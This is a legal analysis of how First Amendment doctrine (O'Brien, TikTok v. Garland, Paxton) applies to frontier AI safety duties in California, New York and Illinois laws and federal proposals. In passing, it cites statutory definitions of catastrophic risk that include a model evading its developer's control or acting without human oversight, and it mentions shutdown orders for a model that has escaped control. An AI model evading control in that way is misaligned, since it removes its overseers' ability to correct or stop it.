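# When Do Frontier AI Safety Duties Burden Speech? Testing, Shutdown, Protocol and Care Duties under the First Amendment

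## Background: speech, conduct and levels of judicial review

If a state orders an AI company to test a model before releasing it, the order could plausibly be described as regulating a dangerous activity or as restricting speech. The model might help someone build a weapon, and governments have long policed risks of that kind. But the model also produces words, its makers decided what went into it, and many people want to read its output. The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech," and it binds the states as well as Congress, so a company that objects to the order can ask a court to block it.

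How closely the court examines the order depends largely on which description of it the court accepts. If the order regulates only conduct, the court may apply no First Amendment review. If the order burdens expression for reasons unrelated to its message, the court usually applies intermediate scrutiny, which many laws survive. If the state has targeted the message, the court applies strict scrutiny, which very few laws survive. Courts face the same choice with the other duties in frontier AI laws and bills: keeping the ability to shut a model down, following a written safety protocol, taking reasonable care against catastrophic harm (mass deaths or very large damage), and holding back a model that fails a test.

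### Where expression might lie in a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. The best known are language models. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, the lawyer Michel Paradis (2024) divides the systems built on them into inputs, algorithms, weights and outputs. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, algorithms process an enormous body of text and adjust the weights until they capture its statistical patterns. People choose the text and the method but not the individual weights. When a user types a question, software converts the words into numbers, combines them with the weights over many rounds of arithmetic to find probable continuations,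 and turns those into readable text.

A developer can release a model by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting customers send requests to the model, or by publishing the weights. If the weights are published, the model is called an open-weight model. Anyone can run or change it, and the developer cannot recall it.

Lawyers have looked for protected expression in four places, one of which is the developer's design choices. Developers select training text, decide what behavior to reward in later rounds of training, and write rules about what the model should refuse. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, likens this work to that of a newspaper editor or a parade organizer. He relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where a majority of the Supreme Court treated a social media company's selection and ranking of posts as expressive activity.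 Barthold concedes that this passage was not strictly necessary to the ruling, since the Court sent the cases back to the lower courts on another ground, but it is still strong guidance about news feeds. For AI, the analogy works best against a law that dictates training data or political tone. A duty to test a model for weapons-related capabilities does not interfere with those choices, at least until the model fails the test.

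The weights are harder to classify. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that weights are almost never anyone's expression, because no human writes them and no human can read them. They were defending SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. Paradis replies that the etchings on a CD are also unreadable until a machine decodes them, and that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC. His reply addresses legibility better than authorship, because a CD decodes into a song that somebody recorded, while nobody wrote the model's answers beforehand. Paradis accepts that weights do not convey discrete ideas as a sentence does, but denies that existing doctrine requires them to.

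Salib (2024) concludes that an AI's output is neither the user's speech nor its creators'. For example, ChatGPT can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which, according to the Lawfare article, OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing. One of the first judges to consider whether AI outputs are speech had similar doubts. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide. Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds, writing that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. The case later settled, so the ruling is only one trial judge's view at an early stage of the case.

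Readers have First Amendment rights of their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the Postal Service would deliver communist propaganda to them. Barthold reads *Lamont* and similar cases to mean that people may receive information from any source, including machines. The cases he quotes all involved human authors, but his argument is hard to dismiss, and his opponents do not dismiss it entirely. The Lawfare article agrees that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government. It treats general-purpose models as tools for expression, which the First Amendment protects less strongly than speech itself. The two sides therefore disagree more about how strongly the government must justify a safety law when the First Amendment applies than about whether it ever applies to AI.

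### The levels of review

The Supreme Court, in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), restated the three standards.

Rational-basis review is the minimum standard that every law must meet. A law passes if a court can conceive of any facts that would make it reasonable, whether or not the legislature had those facts in mind. Courts ordinarily apply only this test when a law does not affect expression. For example, a fire code is a generally applicable law that binds everyone who occupies a building, so a newspaper publisher is not exempt because it prints opinions there.

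Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral laws, which burden speech for reasons unrelated to its message. The government must show that the law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. In the leading case, *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a New York City rule requiring performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician. The city wanted to keep a nearby meadow quiet, regardless of what the bands sang about. A lower court had struck down the rule because the city could have used a milder measure, such as ordering the performers' own technician to stay below a set volume. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the city did not have to choose the least intrusive method.

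Strict scrutiny applies to content-based laws, which single out speech for its topic, idea or message. A ban on posters that criticize the mayor is content-based, and so is a ban on all political posters. To defend such a law, the government must show that it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The Supreme Court said in *Paxton* that strict scrutiny achieves its purpose only if almost every law subjected to it fails.

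The *Paxton* litigation shows how much the level of review can matter. Texas required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual content harmful to minors. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and lifted the block. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that the law regulated speech the state could keep from children and burdened adults only incidentally, and upheld the law by six votes to three. The dissenters wanted strict scrutiny, though they thought the law might well pass it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains that under intermediate scrutiny Texas could prevail even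 if filtering software worked equally well. A company challenging a testing duty would therefore want strict scrutiny, as the websites did, so that it could argue that voluntary testing, or punishing people who misuse models, would restrict less speech.

Under both intermediate and strict scrutiny, the government must show that the harm it fears is real and not conjectural, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024). Frontier AI laws aim largely at disasters that have not happened. That would hardly matter under rational-basis review, but under intermediate scrutiny a state would probably need evidence such as test results or expert testimony to show that the danger is serious and that the duty would reduce it.

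### How courts tell a message from an activity

A law can be content-based in its wording or in its purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech* (2023) illustrates the first with two sign ordinances. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a town restricted political signs more tightly than ideological ones, and the Court held the rule content-based. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), a city put tighter limits on signs advertising something at another location, and the Court held that rule neutral on its face. Officials had to read the signs to apply either rule, but Gilbert's rule depended on a sign's subject, while Austin's depended on its location. Grading an AI model's bioweapons test likewise requires reading the model's answers, but after *City of Austin* that requirement does not by itself make a testing duty content-based.

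A law whose wording looks neutral can be unconstitutional because of its purpose. The federal flag-burning statute in *United States v. Eichman* (1990) did not explicitly distinguish between messages, but the Court threw out a prosecution under it because Congress had acted to suppress what flag burning communicates.

Flag burning is also the standard example of expressive conduct, meaning action that someone intends as a message and that onlookers are likely to understand as one. If a county in drought bans all outdoor fires to prevent wildfires, a protester can no longer burn a flag there, but neither can a neighbor light a bonfire. The ban places an incidental burden on the protester, which is an effect on expression from a law aimed at something else. The Lawfare article views a required safety test the same way: a developer that cannot stop its model from designing bioweapons may have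 to shelve it, and whatever the model might have said is lost as a side effect. Barthold rejects the comparison for chatbots, arguing that when the product is speech, a "duty of care" amounts to a duty to censor.

### The order of questions

Courts do not follow a fixed sequence, but a judge reviewing a frontier AI duty would probably take the questions in roughly this order.

1. Does the duty affect any expression? Writing, images and their publication count. Conduct counts if it meets the test of intended and understood message from *Spence v. Washington* (1974) and *Texas v. Johnson* (1989). Pulling the plug on a data center would rarely qualify, while publishing weights is in dispute.

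2. Does the law aim at that expression, or at conduct? The Supreme Court, in *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986), held that general laws against non-expressive activity draw no First Amendment review even when a bookseller feels the effects. *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) confirmed that rules for commerce or conduct may burden speech incidentally, but it also limits what a state can pass off as such a rule.

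3. Is the reason for the law tied to the message? If the regulated conduct is expressive and the reason is not tied to the message, *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) supplies a form of intermediate scrutiny. If communicating particular information is what triggers the law, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) calls for a more demanding standard, even where the law usually governs conduct.

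4. Does the burden fall on a few speakers? Under *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), a law aimed at a non-expressive activity can still draw review if it singles out people engaged in expression. That case struck down a tax on newsprint and ink.

The second question has become harder for governments to answer in their own favor. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court considered a Colorado law that barred licensed counselors from practicing conversion therapy on minors. Colorado described the law as a regulation of treatment. Eight of the nine justices held that, for a counselor who only talked with clients, the law regulated speech and favored one viewpoint, even though it mostly governed conduct in other settings. The majority recognized two situations in which a burden on speech is incidental: the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct, or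 the law restricts expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to its content, as the outdoor fire ban does. A legislature therefore gains little by labeling a model's answers "capabilities" and must instead show that its rule, like the fire ban, applies for reasons unrelated to what is expressed.

Even if a state persuades a court that its law burdens speech only incidentally, it cannot be certain which standard the court will apply. The Congressional Research Service reports that, on the same day in 2025, two federal appeals courts applied different standards to laws that both considered incidental burdens on speech. The Eighth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to a ban on gender transition procedures for minors that also covered referrals. The Sixth Circuit applied rational-basis review to a licensing rule for online auctioneers. Both laws survived, but a safety duty supported by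 little evidence might be upheld in one court and struck down in the other.

A prior restraint is a government order or permission requirement that stops speech before it occurs, and courts presume it is invalid. A release condition forbids a developer to release a model that fails a test or poses an unreasonable risk. It resembles a prior restraint if releasing a model is speech, but looks more like an ordinary safety permit if release is conduct. The Congressional Research Service notes that governments may license businesses for health and safety reasons unrelated to suppressing speech, and that not all licensing schemes raise the same fear of censorship.

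The outcome also depends heavily on the kind of challenge a company brings. A facial challenge attacks the whole law, and the Supreme Court strikes down laws on that basis only as a last resort. An as-applied challenge, such as the counselor's in *Chiles*, attacks only the law's effect on one party's speech. A court could therefore leave a testing duty in force for the industry but forbid a state to enforce it against a particular developer because of its model's output.

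## What frontier AI safety laws require developers to do

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which combined all five kinds of duty introduced above (testing, shutdown, protocols, care and release). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted narrower laws, which mainly require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. None of the three orders a specific test or requires the ability to shut a model down. Of SB 1047's main duties, these laws directly impose only the protocol duty. The rest appear in the vetoed bill, newer proposals, and any promises companies choose to write into their plans.

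### SB 1047: the duties in their direct form

The final text of California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, if that computing power cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds each year.

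The bill called catastrophic harm "critical harm." The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage in two other cases. In the first, a model carried out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or gave "precise instructions" for them. In the second, a model with little human oversight did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which narrowed its reach over what models tell people.

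The testing duty applied before a developer released a model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Even SB 1047 let the developer choose its own testing procedure, though the developer had to explain in its protocol how that procedure dealt with changes people might later make to the model.

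The shutdown duty began earlier, before training. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a model and the operation of every copy and derivative "controlled by a developer," so a company that had published a model's weights would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers. The bill left the developer to set the conditions for a shutdown in its protocol, and required it to take into account the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure during a shutdown. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have needed to be able to cut off customers with enough computing power to train a covered model.

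The protocol had to contain requirements objective and detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had met them. Senior staff had to make sure employees followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the state attorney general on request. From 2026, it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

The duty of care applied to all of these requirements. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, meaning the care a sensible person would take in the same position. A court deciding whether a developer had met this standard could consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could follow its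 protocol exactly and still lose if the protocol was poor.

Earlier drafts of the bill had used a standard of "reasonable assurance" of safety. In August 2024 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, announced amendments that replaced it with "reasonable care." This shifted the test from how confident a developer could be about its model to how the developer behaved, so a company that worked carefully and still missed a danger would have had a better defense under the final text.

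The care duty also covered more than the shutdown duty. Before release, a developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model, including copies outside its control, would not cause critical harm. The bill did not ban open-weight models, but a developer that published weights would have had to consider what others might do with them.

Finally, the bill prohibited developers from making a model available to customers or the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The same prohibition covered a developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. A court might treat the limit on internal use differently from the limit on release, because internal use has little to do with publishing. No agency had to approve a release in advance, and a bad test result did not automatically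 trigger the prohibition. The developer had to judge whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. If the attorney general disagreed, the state could ask a judge for an injunction, and an order not to release a model would look much more like a prior restraint than a fine imposed afterward would.

If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums are about $10 million and $30 million. The state could also seek damages.

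### SB 53: publish a plan and follow it

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but has no minimum training cost, according to the text in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Computing power that the developer uses for later modifications counts toward the total. Most of the demanding duties fall only on "large frontier developers," those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

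SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
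- evade the control of its developer or user.

As in SB 1047, there is an exception for information that people can already get elsewhere.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework," the statute's name for a safety protocol. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could become dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, and the security of unreleased weights. The company largely decides what to promise on each subject, but breaking a promise is a violation.

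If a developer's framework commits it to testing every new model for bioweapons capabilities before release and the developer skips the test, the attorney general can sue, even though SB 53 does not mention such a test. A developer that commits only to "appropriate evaluations" has a much looser obligation. Every framework must address dangerous capabilities, but a company may revise its framework, and even weaken it, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

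SB 53 reflects the other SB 1047 duties only indirectly. Its closest provision to a shutdown duty requires developers to describe how they identify and respond to safety incidents. A developer could promise in that description to shut down a misbehaving model, but it does not have to. The phrase "due care" appears only in the legislature's findings, which impose no obligation. A developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the law does not forbid deployment if the assessments are alarming.

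Most of the duties SB 53 imposes directly are disclosure duties. When a developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results in that report. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All developers must report critical safety incidents, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

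California does not dictate a test or stop a release, so its law avoids the strongest First Amendment objections to SB 1047. But the law requires companies to write and publish things, and compelled speech also raises constitutional questions. John Bailey defends the policy in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

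### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a bill closer to SB 1047. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act of June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act that December, and she signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment removed the deployment ban and replaced much of the act with California's language, as described in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

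Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. All three states now use the same thresholds for models and large developers and the same definition of catastrophic risk. They differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and oversight.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |
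| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Filing required before operating in the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

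The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The penalty is $1,000 a day. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The act gives officials no power to reject a statement because they think a model is dangerous. The requirement therefore resembles a business registration more than a license to release a model, although the state office may ask for additional information and write further rules.

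Illinois's audit requirement is the first of its kind in a state frontier AI law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and disclosure rules. The auditor checks the developer's procedures and does not have to test the model itself, so if the developer commits to few tests in its framework, the auditor will have few to verify.

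Other legislatures may adopt similar requirements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), identifies an emerging consensus that developers should have to implement and publish safety frameworks, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among its examples.

California, however, may return to more direct regulation. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, a cap on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) and emergency authority for the state to shut AI down. SB 1047 would only have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to plan for doing so, whereas Newsom's proposal would let an official order a shutdown. A company would have a stronger First Amendment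 argument against an order issued because of what a model had told people than against one issued because the model had escaped its developer's control.

### No court test yet

No legal challenge to SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 had come to light by early December 2026. One reason is that two of the laws have not taken effect. Another is that the third mostly requires large companies to do what, according to its own findings, the major developers already did voluntarily. A company that already publishes a safety framework has little to gain from challenging a requirement to have one.

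The federal government has also threatened to sue. In late 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome." Six months later, AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no indication that the White House had sued a state over an AI law. Developers have been more willing to challenge other kinds of AI law. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, sued over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data.

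### Federal proposals at the end of 2026

Congress has not enacted a comprehensive AI law. The three states have prepared for one by letting developers who follow equivalent federal standards satisfy certain state duties (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026).

In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This ban could suspend much of the state legislation described above. AP reported that leading members of both parties harshly criticized the draft.

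Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating a draft bill that Politico published in October. The Next Web (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the bill would let the government block a model's release only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

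Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A developer could not comply by testing a model or writing a better protocol, because the bill would forbid the model itself.

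The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027. As long as the commitments remain voluntary, companies can decline to sign, and the commitments impose no legal duty that a company could challenge.

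### Five sample duties

The constitutional analysis is easier with the duties separated, because a single statute can combine several of them and a court can strike down one while leaving the others in force. In generic form they are:

1. A testing duty requires a developer to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, before or after release. The developer complies by running the test, whatever the result.

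2. A shutdown duty requires a developer to be able to stop the training and operation of the copies it controls. It does not extend to copies that other people have made from published weights.

3. A protocol duty requires a developer to adopt a written safety protocol and follow it. All three enacted laws contain this duty. They also require publication, which is a separate burden because a company can follow a protocol without showing it to the public.

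4. A care duty requires a developer to take reasonable care that its model does not cause catastrophic harm. The law leaves the precautions open, and a court may decide only after a disaster whether they were adequate.

5. A release condition, which holds back a model that fails a test or poses an unreasonable risk, is the only one of the five that, by its own terms, can keep a finished model from the public.

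## United States v. O'Brien: the test for laws that burden expression incidentally

If a court decides that a safety duty regulates conduct but incidentally burdens expression, it will probably apply the test that the Supreme Court devised in United States v. O'Brien, a case about a burned draft card. The test is a form of intermediate scrutiny, and governments usually pass it, so much of the argument over frontier AI duties is about whether the test applies to them.

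### The draft card case

On March 31, 1966, David O'Brien and three companions burned their draft registration certificates on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse. The draft law already punished anyone who forged or altered a certificate, and in 1965 Congress had extended it to anyone who knowingly destroyed or mutilated one. O'Brien told the jury that he had wanted other people to reconsider their views of the draft and the armed forces, but the jury convicted him.

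A federal appeals court held the 1965 amendment unconstitutional. Draft regulations already required men to keep their certificates with them at all times, so the judges thought that Congress could only have meant to single out protesters. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), seven justices disagreed and one dissented, on the separate ground that the Court should first decide whether a peacetime draft was lawful. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when someone combines speech and nonspeech in one act, the government may regulate the nonspeech part, even at some cost to the speech, on four conditions:

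1. The regulation is within the government's constitutional power.
2. It furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest has nothing to do with suppressing free expression.
4. The incidental restriction on expression is "no greater than is essential" to further the interest.

The draft card law met all four requirements. Congress has the power to raise armies. The certificates proved that a man had registered, helped him and his draft board reach each other, and reminded him to report a change of address. A ban on destroying them also made forgery easier to trace, and Warren could think of no more precise way to keep them available.

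The third condition causes the most trouble for AI laws. The Court said that the government had punished O'Brien only for the "noncommunicative impact" of his conduct, which was to make his certificate unusable. He would have broken the same law and done the same harm by burning it alone in his kitchen. Warren contrasted this with *Stromberg v. California* (1931), where the Court struck down a law against displaying a flag or banner as a sign of opposition to organized government. California feared the flag's communicative impact, meaning the effect it had because people understood its message. A law aimed at that kind of harm does not qualify for the *O'Brien* test.

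O'Brien also argued that Congress had really wanted to silence protesters. He had some evidence, since a Senate committee had complained of "defiant" destruction of draft cards by "dissident persons." Warren refused to strike down the law because of its supporters' motives, since one legislator's reason for speaking in favor of a bill may not be another's reason for voting for it. Kenneth Karst, in the encyclopedia entry *O'Brien, United States v.*, considers it clear from the legislative history that Congress was aiming at antiwar protest. Later cases have made it easier to challenge a law over its purpose. In *Eichman*, the flag-burning case described earlier, the Court struck down a neutrally worded statute because of Congress's purpose. A legislator who promotes a testing bill by complaining about chatbots' politics would therefore give developers useful evidence of the bill's purpose.

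### When conduct counts as expression

The test matters only if the regulated conduct expresses something. Warren doubted that "an apparently limitless variety of conduct" becomes speech whenever a person intends to express an idea, but he assumed for the sake of argument that burning the card did. The Court explained more fully when conduct is expressive in *Spence v. Washington* (1974). A man had hung an American flag upside down from his apartment window, with a peace symbol taped to it, to protest the invasion of Cambodia and the killings at Kent State University. The Court found that he intended to convey a particular message and that people who saw the flag were very likely to understand the message.

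Whether conduct counts as expression depends on its context. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), a protester had burned a flag at the end of a march during the Republican National Convention, and Texas conceded that he was expressing himself. The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted him with a tired person who drags a flag through the mud, knowing this will offend people but not meaning to express an idea. Texas could have prosecuted both under the same statute, but only the protester had a First Amendment defense. He won because Texas wanted to protect the flag as a symbol of national unity, an interest tied to the flag's message. The Court applies *O'Brien*'s "relatively lenient standard" only when the state's interest is unrelated to the message.

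*Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006) made it harder for institutions to claim that their conduct is expressive. Law schools wanted to keep military recruiters off campus to protest the military's policy on gay service members, and Congress threatened their universities' federal funding. The Court pointed out that a student who saw recruiters interviewing elsewhere would not know whether the school was protesting or its interview rooms were full. The conduct was not inherently expressive because the schools had to explain its message in words. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, people could turn any conduct into speech by talking about it.

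Suppose a developer announces that it will skip a required safety test as a protest against regulation. Under *Rumsfeld*, the announcement is speech, but skipping the test is not. Whether conduct is expressive matters less if the developer can show that the law restricts something that is already speech, such as a pamphlet, because it then doesn't have to prove that its conduct is expressive. Barthold would argue that a model's answers are already speech. Developers made a similar argument about source code in the encryption, DVD and gun-file cases, several of which courts decided under the *O'Brien* test.

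### What "essential" now means

The Court has since read the fourth condition more loosely than its wording suggests, so a law can meet it even if a milder alternative exists. In *United States v. Albertini* (1985), the Court upheld the conviction of a man who returned to a military base to take part in a political demonstration after a commanding officer had barred him. It held that a neutral rule meets the fourth condition if the government would achieve its interest less effectively without the rule. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism*, the Central Park bandshell case, the Court used the same formula and added that the rule must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

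This matters for a testing duty. If "essential" had its ordinary meaning, a developer could argue that voluntary testing already finds nearly all dangerous models, so the state does not need to compel testing. Under *Albertini* and *Ward*, the state can answer that a mandatory test would catch a few more.

Governments can still lose on this point, as Massachusetts did in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014). The Court struck down its buffer zones around abortion clinics because the state had not seriously considered milder measures that had worked elsewhere. California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on published safety plans. Another state that forbids developers to release certain models should expect to explain why such plans are not enough. It could reply that nobody has yet shown that the plans work, whereas the alternatives in *McCullen* had already worked in other places.

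### TikTok v. Garland

The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to two technology laws in 2025. The first, a federal law, made it unlawful to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless the app's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control of it. All nine justices voted to uphold the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the ban was due to begin.

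The Court was not sure that the First Amendment applied. Congress had regulated who could control a company, and no precedent treated such a rule as a direct regulation of expression. But a ban on a platform with 170 million American users plainly burdened what those users could say and see. The justices admitted that they had no clear framework for deciding when a law about non-expressive activity needs First Amendment review because it disproportionately burdens speakers. They assumed that the First Amendment applied without deciding whether it did. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected because she thought precedent left no doubt that it applied. A judge could likewise uphold a testing duty without deciding whether model weights or answers are speech, and the next developer to sue could raise the question again.

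In *TikTok*, the government gave two reasons for the law. One was to stop China from collecting Americans' personal data, which the Court considered neutral toward any message. The other was to stop China from secretly manipulating what users saw, which looks much more like an objection to content. The Court did not decide how to review a law with mixed reasons. It found that Congress would have passed the law for data protection alone, noting that the House report was overwhelmingly about data and that no legislator seemed to dispute the risk. People support AI bills for many reasons, from fear of pandemics to fear of propaganda. After *TikTok*, a state has a better chance of defending such a bill in court if the record shows that concerns about weapons and loss of control would have been enough to pass it.

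ByteDance also argued that China was unlikely to use TikTok for spying because China had better methods. The Court answered that legislators often have to act on forecasts without complete evidence. It was enough that Congress had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China had not yet used TikTok in this way. A state defending a law meant to prevent disasters that have never happened would cite this passage, but it should not rely on the passage too heavily. The Court deferred to Congress partly because the case involved national security and foreign policy, where state legislatures have a much smaller role. The government also had a record of China's long effort to gather data on Americans and of years of failed negotiations with ByteDance. A state would need comparable evidence, such as results from tests on existing models.

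On the fourth condition, the Court stressed that Congress had imposed only a "conditional ban," which would end once ByteDance sold the app. TikTok had proposed disclosure rules and limits on data sharing instead, but under *Ward* the government did not have to choose the least restrictive means. A release condition is also a conditional ban, since the developer may release the model after dealing with the danger.

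Another passage helps developers, though. TikTok could not escape the law by changing what appeared on its platform, and the Court took that as a sign of neutrality. But a developer whose model fails a bioweapons test can often escape a release condition by training the model to give different answers.

The justices decided the case only a week after argument, and they warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis. Justice Neil Gorsuch voted to uphold the law but had "serious reservations" about calling it content-neutral.

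### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

The second case concerned the Texas age-verification law described earlier. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) had to explain why a law that applied to websites because of their sexual content should escape strict scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, compared it to the draft card law. Nobody has a right to destroy a draft card, because it is a government document with uses of its own. In his view, neither adults nor children have a right to see material that is obscene for minors without first proving their age, so the burden on adults was a side effect of regulating something the First Amendment does not protect.

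To support the comparison, Thomas relied on an earlier case for the idea that when speech has protected and unprotected features, courts can treat the unprotected features as "nonspeech." This stretches the 1968 test considerably, because O'Brien burned his draft card, while visitors to the Texas websites were looking at pictures and videos.

A state could try the same argument for AI, claiming that working instructions for a biological weapon are unprotected because they are integral to a crime, and that a duty to block them burdens a model's other answers only incidentally. But the Court has spent decades defining what is obscene for minors and has no comparable category for dangerous science. A question about how a pathogen spreads is far more likely to come from a student than from a terrorist. The Cato Institute article *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* argues that courts must confine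 the ruling to material harmful to minors. Thomas himself accepted that for fully protected speech, the level of scrutiny is the same whether a law bans the speech or merely burdens it.

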